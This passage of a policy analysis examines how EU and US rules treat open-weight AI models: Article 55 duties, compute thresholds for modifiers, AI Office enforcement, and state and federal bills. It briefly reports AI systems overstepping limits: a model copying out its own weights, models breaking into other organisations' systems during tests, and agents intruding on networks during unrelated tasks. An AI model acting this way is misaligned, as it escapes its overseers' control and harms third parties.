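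*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. That would fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the most advanced ones. Open models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer be presumed to have such capabilities, so their providers could claim the exemption again and stop keeping the technical documentation, unless the Commission showed that the models had those capabilities anyway. However, a model whose capabilities made it dangerous would still be just as dangerous after newer models overtook it.

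## Duties and enforcement once weights are public

The provider of an open model with systemic risk must meet the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act as well as the ordinary documentation requirements. These duties are harder to meet once the weights are public, because the provider gives up most of its control over the model at release.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) requires the provider to:

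- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

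The European Commission expects the provider to assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which starts with the main training run and includes the model's use. The provider of a closed model can end that use by switching the model off, but use of an open model may never end, since someone could still be running a copy ten years later.

| Duty | Before release | After the weights are public |
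|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Results can delay or stop the release | Results can support warnings and improve later versions |
| Mitigation | Provider can filter the training data, train refusals or hold back the weights | Provider can publish a safer version, which users may ignore |
| Incident reporting | Provider has full records of its own tests | Provider relies on researchers, victims and the press |
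| Security | Prevents theft of the weights | Still protects unreleased versions, but not the published weights |

Security is the only duty that clearly loses its purpose once the weights are public. The recital behind it calls for protection along the whole lifecycle "if appropriate", which could allow a provider to stop protecting a file that anyone can download. Evaluation and mitigation remain useful after release, but they can prevent harm from the released version only if the provider carries them out beforehand.

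The duty to report incidents continues after release, but the provider has much less to report. The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including theft of the weights and a model copying out its own weights. It also counts malfunctions that lead to deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights law. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital, the provider has no logs of the attack and may never learn which model was used. A cloud company that hosted the model might have logs, but Article 55 does not apply to it unless it is also the provider.

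### What the Code of Practice says about open weights

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter has no general exemption for open models, but several of its commitments depend on how a provider releases its model.

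Signatories to the Code agree to choose mitigations that suit the release strategy and withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. For open weights, refusal training alone would probably fall short of this standard. The Code's examples of mitigations include filtering the training data and giving people access in stages, such as by withholding the weights at first. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for three months, watch for misuse and then decide whether to publish the weights. The trial would show how people misuse the model with its refusals in place, but the developer would have to test for itself what they could do after removing them. Under the Code, signatories' evaluations should match the methods realistic attackers would use, including fine-tuning.

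The security commitments last until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. Each strong open release can therefore end the security commitments for weaker closed models. This is sensible if the open model is better at every dangerous task, but a closed model that is weaker overall could still be better at designing pathogens.

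The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An open-weight provider will often learn of an incident late, so the deadlines put little pressure on it.

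Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, while Meta is the best-known company that has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Providers that have not signed must show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

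### Who answers for a modified model

Under the law, a company that downloads an open model and changes it is a "downstream modifier". According to the European Commission, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

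The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and exclude major changes to small ones. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

A modifier that becomes a provider needs to cover only its own changes and data in its documentation, copyright policy and training summary. However, if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

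If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains the only provider. One of the Commission's reasons for the rule is that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Removing a model's refusals is predictable and takes a tiny fraction of its training compute, so a provider of open weights should include it in the risk assessment before release. The provider is not responsible for everything others later do with the model, but it can be at fault for ignoring an obvious modification.

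### A modification that crosses the systemic-risk threshold

Suppose a company trains an open model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, all of it spent on adjusting the model's parameters. A second company downloads the weights, trains the model further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the second company added less than one third of the original compute, which would be about 2.67 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is not a provider under the indicative criterion. The first company did not carry out or commission the extra training, so the Commission does not count that training as part of the first company's model, and apparently neither company has to notify the Commission.

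The outcome depends on who does the work and what they know:

| Who trains the model further | Compute added | Total | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original developer | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Must notify; exemption ends |
| Another company | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Not a provider under the indicative criterion |
| Another company | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 | Provider of a model with presumed systemic risk |
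| Another company that cannot learn or estimate the original's compute | 2.5 × 10^24 | Unknown to it | Provider, because the threshold falls to 3.3 × 10^22 |

The last row follows from paragraph 64. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the relative threshold with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk. The second company's compute is 75 times the lower figure. This replacement threshold could matter in practice because an exempt open provider does not have to document its training compute. But if the developer has published the number of training tokens, the modifier can usually estimate the compute.

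The gap exists only when the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to anything smaller does not reach the threshold. It widens when several companies modify a model in turn. If four companies each add just under a third to the compute of the model they start from, 8 × 10^24 FLOP becomes about 2.5 × 10^25. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" in such a chain is the first model or the latest one.

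The definition of training compute may widen the gap. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly adjusts the parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it uses a broader count that includes generating private training data. The second company could use another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data, bringing the broad total to 1.35 × 10^25, and argue that its modification is still under the one-third threshold. The Commission could answer that the broader count applies because the question is whether the resulting model has systemic risk.

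There is good reason to doubt that the second company escapes, because the one-third rule is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model. The law did not presume that the model had systemic risk before the modification but does afterwards, and the Commission could call that a significant change in systemic risk. The company could reply that crossing the threshold doesn't show that the change was large, since a model at 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP would cross it after a trivial amount of fine-tuning.

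The Act's text also supports treating the company as a provider. Article 3(3) covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name, and under recital 97, modifying a model can produce a new one. Neither contains a one-third threshold. The compute used to train the reused weights counts towards the modified model's total, so that model belongs in the systemic-risk category if anyone is its provider. A court could find it odd for the Act to classify a model as a systemic risk but make nobody responsible for it.

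The Commission can also designate the modified model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The duties apply only if the model has a provider, but the test results that support designation could also help identify one. If the modified model matches the leading models and the original did not, the modification probably changed its capabilities significantly, which makes the second company a provider under the Commission's main test.

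The gap comes more from the Commission's rule of thumb than from the Act, and the Commission can close it case by case. Finding the model is harder. A company that relies on the one-third rule will not notify anyone, and by the time the AI Office notices, the weights may have been public for months. The Commission could require a notification whenever a modification takes a model above 10^25 FLOP and uses more than a small minimum, such as 10^23 FLOP. That would exclude hobbyists, and the AI Office would still learn that the model exists.

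### Developers who exclude the EU market

A developer outside the EU can also pass the provider's duties to another company. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the guidelines, if a model first goes to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product it sells in the EU, the European Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market along with the product. The developer is normally the model's provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products meant for the EU, the company that built the product becomes the provider.

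Suppose a laboratory in Singapore publishes a model under a licence that excludes the EU, and a firm in Toronto builds it into an office assistant that it sells in Vienna. The Toronto firm is now the model's provider. It has to document training it did not carry out and publish a summary of the training data, which it has never seen. It cannot use the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes a region does not grant free access and use. If the model has systemic risk, the firm also has to evaluate it and report serious incidents.

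The rule makes someone responsible for every model that enters the EU inside a product, and the Toronto firm chose to bring this one in. But the firm knows far less about the model than the laboratory does and may be unable to get the missing information. Before selling in the EU, a sensible firm would negotiate for the records or choose another model. If enough firms did so, the laboratory would lose business by excluding the EU.

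What counts as a clear exclusion is uncertain for an open-weight model. Offering a download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, so a laboratory acts inconsistently if its licence forbids use in the EU but anyone there can download the files. Blocking EU downloads, as Meta has done for some Llama models, makes the exclusion more convincing. The guidelines do not require a block or address copies that other people upload without one.

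### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules. Christoph describes three powers that it can use in sequence:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or the scientific panel issues an alert. The provider has to give access, including to source code.
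3. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

Before asking a provider for access or measures, the AI Office can start a "structured dialogue" with it. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle without a formal finding against them.

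Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, which includes many smaller developers of open models. The Commission can also impose fines for misleading answers and for refusing access (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The power to demand access to a model adds little once its weights are public, because the AI Office can download them like anyone else. It still needs Article 91 to get records of the training data, compute and internal tests. Fines may be harder to collect from a developer with no assets in Europe, because a foreign court need not enforce the Commission's decision. A large Chinese company with a European cloud business has assets there, but a small laboratory may have none.

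The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times report that put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The AI Office can also draw on its scientific panel and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

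Outsiders can help find violations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on a model to report its provider. The channel could be particularly useful for open models, since those companies often test the weights closely before using them.

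### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

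The copyright questions can apply to any open model, because the exemption does not remove the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary. The safety questions fit open models less well. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said these questions covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. Developers can do little to monitor a model that runs on other people's computers.

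The Commission has not published the list of recipients, and no public source confirms that any of them is Chinese or develops mainly open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports Virkkunen's statement that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Cornelißen adds that they went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Both descriptions would fit several Chinese developers, and a list of more than 30 providers probably includes some that publish weights.

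The publicly known cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems during tests last summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, it asked for more information in November, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed in response. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing a model from each company. No fine, formal evaluation under Article 92 or order to withdraw a model appears to be public.

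Four months is a short time, and Christoph notes that the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. But because the focus has been on two closed developers, nobody yet knows how the AI Office would handle a dangerous open model.

The two cases also raise the question of whether the Act covers tests before release, which matters more for open models than for closed ones. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, calls this a structural gap. The Commission's position is harder to reconcile with that view, since it dates the lifecycle from the start of the main training run and expects notification before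 training ends if the model will pass 10^25 FLOP.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission can still require a closed developer to fix its model after release. With an open model, it could only punish the developer for skipping the evaluation, because the weights would already be public. The threat of a fine might persuade a company with European customers to test properly, but it would have less effect on one without them. The AI Office encourages providers to cooperate informally during training, which may be its best chance to influence an open release.

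### What withdrawal can achieve

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means keeping a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a closed model can do all of this by shutting down access.

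The provider of an open model can delete the official files, end its own hosted service and ask people to destroy their copies, but it cannot force them to. It may not be able to cancel their permission to use the model either, because Apache 2.0 grants an irrevocable copyright licence. Article 93 is directed at providers, and someone who re-uploads an old copy is probably not a provider, since placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time.

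Withdrawal could still reduce use considerably. Companies with legal departments would stop building on the model, and European cloud services would probably stop offering it. The effect would be greatest for the largest models, which most people have to run on someone else's servers. The weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Withdrawal would have less effect on a criminal group or a foreign state, which could rent or buy its own servers, and on the use of smaller models, which run on a laptop.

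The AI Office would also struggle to find out who uses the model. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. It compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and which later cost billions of dollars to remove. Inspectors could at least find that equipment, whereas a model may be inside a supplier's software under another name.

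Withdrawing a popular model could also disrupt honest European businesses within days, while attackers kept their copies. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that European companies are adopting more Chinese open-weight models, and that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial software. The Commission would have a better case for withdrawal if a safe replacement were available, or if most of the danger came from ordinary users.

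### What hosting platforms could do

Most people find open models through a few websites, especially Hugging Face. The European Commission treats the developer who uploads a model, rather than the site that hosts it, as the provider, so hosting sites do not have the duties in Article 55. They can still remove the official files, block downloads from the EU or put a warning on the model's page.

Finding copies is harder. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but users compress, merge and fine-tune models, and any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. A platform could look for related models by checking descriptions or comparing weights, though it would miss some and might remove harmless ones. People could also move to Chinese platforms or share files directly.

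The Digital Services Act may give authorities some leverage over platforms that host model weights. A platform can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content online, which the Act defines broadly as information that breaks EU or national law in itself or through a related activity. The weights of a model that the Commission has ordered off the market might meet this definition, but no court appears to have decided the question. The argument would be weaker for a copy fine-tuned by someone who has no duties under the AI Act.

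Platforms could do more before a large model goes public. For example, they could hold uploads above a certain size until the developer names the responsible company, states the training compute and links to the training summary. Any false statement would then at least be on record. A developer could avoid the check by publishing the files on its own website, but it would lose much of the audience that makes an open release worthwhile.

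## Open-weight exemptions in United States rules

The United States has no general federal law on AI models, and open release matters under some of its existing rules but not others. The White House's voluntary testing framework, as officials described it in August 2026, excludes open-weight models, however capable. California and New York regulate developers according to training compute and revenue, and neither exempts open models. Congress is considering stricter bills, one of which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

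### The White House testing framework

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for tests of advanced models before release. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* explains that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier plan had set 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licensing or permit system for new models.

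On 4 August officials described the resulting framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that "state-of-the-art" refers to performance on hacking and cybersecurity benchmarks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google will probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

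Taking part is a burden because, during the review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. The review is voluntary, but Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip, particularly if someone raises safety concerns afterwards. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the framework as a "de facto" licensing system.

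Reports differ on the scope of the exemption for open models. Axios reported that the framework excludes open models in general, while *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Ramkumar and Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. The difference has little practical effect, because Chinese laboratories were unlikely to submit models to a voluntary American programme. None of these reports mentions a level of capability above which an open model would lose the exemption. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

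The exemption seems to depend only on whether people can download the weights. If so, a model under Meta's Llama licence would qualify for it, even though the model fails the European Commission's licence test. The reports leave unclear how the exemption applies when a company sells access to a model for some weeks before publishing the weights. The company could call the model open from the start, but nobody outside the company could download the weights during that period.

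### Reasons for the exemption, and objections to it

The administration has favoured open models since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which argued that they help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards. Ramkumar presents the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offers another explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. A review that delays only closed models gives their smaller open rivals an advantage, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some people expect it to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders.

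Chinese developers, who make most of the best open models, also get that advantage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework could give them a boost, "which is probably not what they want". Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, replied that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models, and that restricting their use is a separate dispute about access and government purchasing.

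Another defence of the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because users can remove them within minutes. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* addresses this argument and describes a test by Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI. He asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. But the ease of removing safeguards is a reason to test differently. Before release, government testers could remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them.

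The exemption may not last. The day after the briefing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to extend it to powerful open-weight models. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the president issued a further executive order on 29 September, accompanied by an industry accord. Two weeks after the order, Conner still listed the framework's coverage among its unanswered questions.

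*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. If that demand extends to developers of open models, the August exemption already protects them less than it did. Either way, an exemption in an unpublished document is a weak basis for a company's plans, because officials can change it without a vote or public notice.

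### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

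New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers, so a laboratory with no revenue can still be a frontier developer.

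Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. A large developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessment for each new model. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for a violation. It does not approve models or set a level of risk above which a developer must keep the weights private.

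Open release does not remove any of these duties. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which closely fits publishing weights. Some of the duties do shrink once the weights are public. The risk plan has to cover security only for unreleased weights, so a developer has no duty to secure weights it has published. The developer of an open model will also learn of fewer incidents, for the same reasons as under the AI Act.

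Under the revenue test, the requirements for an open developer depend on who owns it. Meta counts as large even if it earns nothing from a model it gives away, because the test includes all its revenue. A start-up that spends $2 billion of investors' money on an open model and earns $40 million has to publish only the short report. Companies with little revenue therefore have fewer requirements, but the start-up's model may be just as dangerous as Meta's.

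SB 53 also leaves a gap when one company trains a model and another trains it further. Suppose the first company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and the second trains it with another 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither company is a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The EU's one-third rule would at least treat the second company as a provider, because its training used 37.5% as much compute as the original training.

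### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but sorts developers by spending as well as revenue over the previous 36 months:

| Category | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months |
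|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large developer would have to publish a risk framework and pay for an independent audit every year. A very large one would also need an assessment by a government-licensed private verification organisation. A developer moves to a higher category only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. This helps open developers, although the rules don't mention them, because a company that gives its models away and earns little could spend billions and stay in the lowest category.

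The definitions in the bill's July text contain no exemption for open weights. They list "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that had offered a model through its own servers for six months could therefore not rely on its original disclosure when it published the weights. This is sensible because publication removes the monitoring and bans that the original assessment may have relied on.

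The bill also limits the marginal-risk defence of open release. The July text disregards information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could cite a textbook but not a rival's open model. Without that limit, each open release could lower the standard for the next.

However, the bill's test for a developer's safeguards is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An open developer could count the benefits of openness, such as outside research and cheaper access. It would have a weaker argument under the AI Act, where those benefits do not affect whether a model has systemic risk.

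Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills, with no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation.

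### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would carry out the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

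The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For an open model, such an order would be useful only if the government learned about the danger before the developer published the weights, and during the first 18 months the government would have no evaluators inside the company to detect it.

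Hashim and colleagues do not report an open-weight exemption in any of the three bills. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises an older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, whose definition of "deploy" expressly includes releasing an open-source system. The bill would require developers of systems above 10^26 operations to take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, and a developer that broke the rules could pay $1 million a day.

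None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Would approval and liability end open release?

Opponents of strict rules argue that no careful company would publish weights if it were held responsible for everything others later did with them. The dispute became prominent in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was among those who warned that the bill would damage open-source development, because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

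Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, responded by amending it. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies that the developer controlled, and a company that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model would become responsible for its own version. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, but for a different reason. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people used them. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which doesn't contain the shutdown duty or the liability rule.

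The amendment on fine-tuning dealt with only expensive modifications. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained exposed to claims over the most predictable kind of misuse. This was harsh on open developers, but there is a case for it, because the developer can foresee this misuse, while the person who removes the refusals may be anonymous and unable to pay compensation.

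The SAFE AI Act's liability rule may be narrower than its critics would fear, because it concerns unintended actions by a model, such as an agent breaking into another company's network during an unrelated task. The rule might not cover a criminal who downloads a model and orders it to attack a hospital, since the criminal intended the attack. Liability is harder to determine when an agent behaves badly after someone else has fine-tuned it, because the fault could lie in the original training or in the modification.

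The sponsors have so far defended the bill in general terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" and describes the emergency power as targeted at serious and immediate danger. Maloy says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems are widely used. The announcement does not mention open weights, so it does not answer the objection about modified versions. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

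A safe harbour, a legal protection for developers who meet set conditions, could settle part of the dispute. Congress could protect a developer from claims over other people's versions of its model if the developer had tested the model with its refusals removed and published a summary of the results. But the protection would need a limit on how dangerous the model could be. Otherwise a developer could publish the weights and remain immune even if its own tests showed that the model could help someone build a pathogen.

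Requiring approval is a more serious obstacle for small developers than liability, because they have to pay for an evaluation and wait for the result. Open release could continue if an agency approved most models quickly and refused only those that failed specific tests, but this depends on the standard it applied. With today's methods, no open-weight model could pass if the agency required safeguards that users couldn't remove. Most open models would probably pass if it instead tested whether they could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards.

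### Free speech and export controls

A licensing law for open weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Opponents can rely on cases about encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a mathematician did not need a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

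The case for protecting weights is weaker than the case for protecting source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them as programmers can from code. Researchers do study weights, however, and can learn something from published weights about how to build a model. No American court appears to have decided whether that is enough for weights to be protected.

Even if weights are speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted the program's function. A government could use the same argument to defend limits on a model that helps people attack computer networks. The MONITOR Act would be the hardest of the three bills to defend, because courts are especially suspicious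 of rules that require permission before publication. An emergency order based on test results for one model would be easier to defend.

Transparency laws raise a different problem because they force companies to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer might cite that case against SB 53, but a requirement to give a factual account of safety tests is easier to defend than a requirement to disclose a company's opinion on hate speech.

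United States export controls generally do not cover technology that its owner has published for anyone to read. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted models with published weights. Under this rule, a company would have needed a licence to send its model's weights to some foreign customers, but not to post them publicly online. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

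The Biden administration had reasons for that exception. In 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA, which advises on telecommunications and information policy, recommended monitoring open models without restricting them for the time being. It proposed that the government collect evidence on their risks and benefits, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks became large enough. That plan allowed for adding a ceiling later, but the exemption reported in August 2026 has no ceiling.

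Officials have considered other measures against Chinese open models, according to Axios. One is an order that would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another is to use the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The list is poorly suited to this because it mainly restricts what Americans send to a foreign company, whereas a downloaded model comes from one. Rules for American cloud services would have more effect on large models, because few people can run them on their own machines.

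### The same open model under each design

Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to publish the weights free of charge under Apache 2.0. The model is among the best at finding ways into computer networks. The company had $800 million in revenue last year, and over the past three years it has earned $1.5 billion and spent $3 billion on AI development.

| Rule or proposal | Before the company publishes the weights | Afterwards |
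|---|---|---|
| White House framework, as reported in August 2026 | No review | No restriction |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Publish a risk plan and a summary of the risk assessment | Report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a risk framework and a disclosure for the model | Annual audits; the government could suspend deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval, if the model counts as advanced | Copies remain in use even if the government changes its mind |
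| SAFE AI Act draft | Government tests; the Commerce Secretary can block release | Liability for the model's unintended actions |
| EU AI Act, for comparison | Assess and reduce systemic risks; no open-source exemption | Continue to assess risks and report incidents |

SB 53 would require the company to describe the danger but would not stop the release. A company that concluded the risk was acceptable could publish the weights on the same day as its report. Only the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would reliably let someone outside the company decide on the release before publication. The July FRONTIER Act would allow the government to suspend the model, but the company is too small to need the licensed assessment most likely to uncover the danger in time.

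If better algorithms let the company train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act would no longer cover it. The EU would still presume that the model posed systemic risk. The White House framework would still exempt it, although a closed model with the same hacking ability would go to the government for review.

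## Five releases put through the combined tests

Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Mistral Large 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Swiss model Apertus are all open-weight models large enough to count as general-purpose. Their developers released them after 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for such models began, so none can use the grace period for older models. OpenAI released its model three days after the cutoff. No authority appears to have ruled on any of the five. The results below come from applying the Act and the European Commission's guidelines to public information.

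Training compute is the least certain part. The standard formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Commission also counts compute beyond pre-training, so the true totals are higher than these estimates.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

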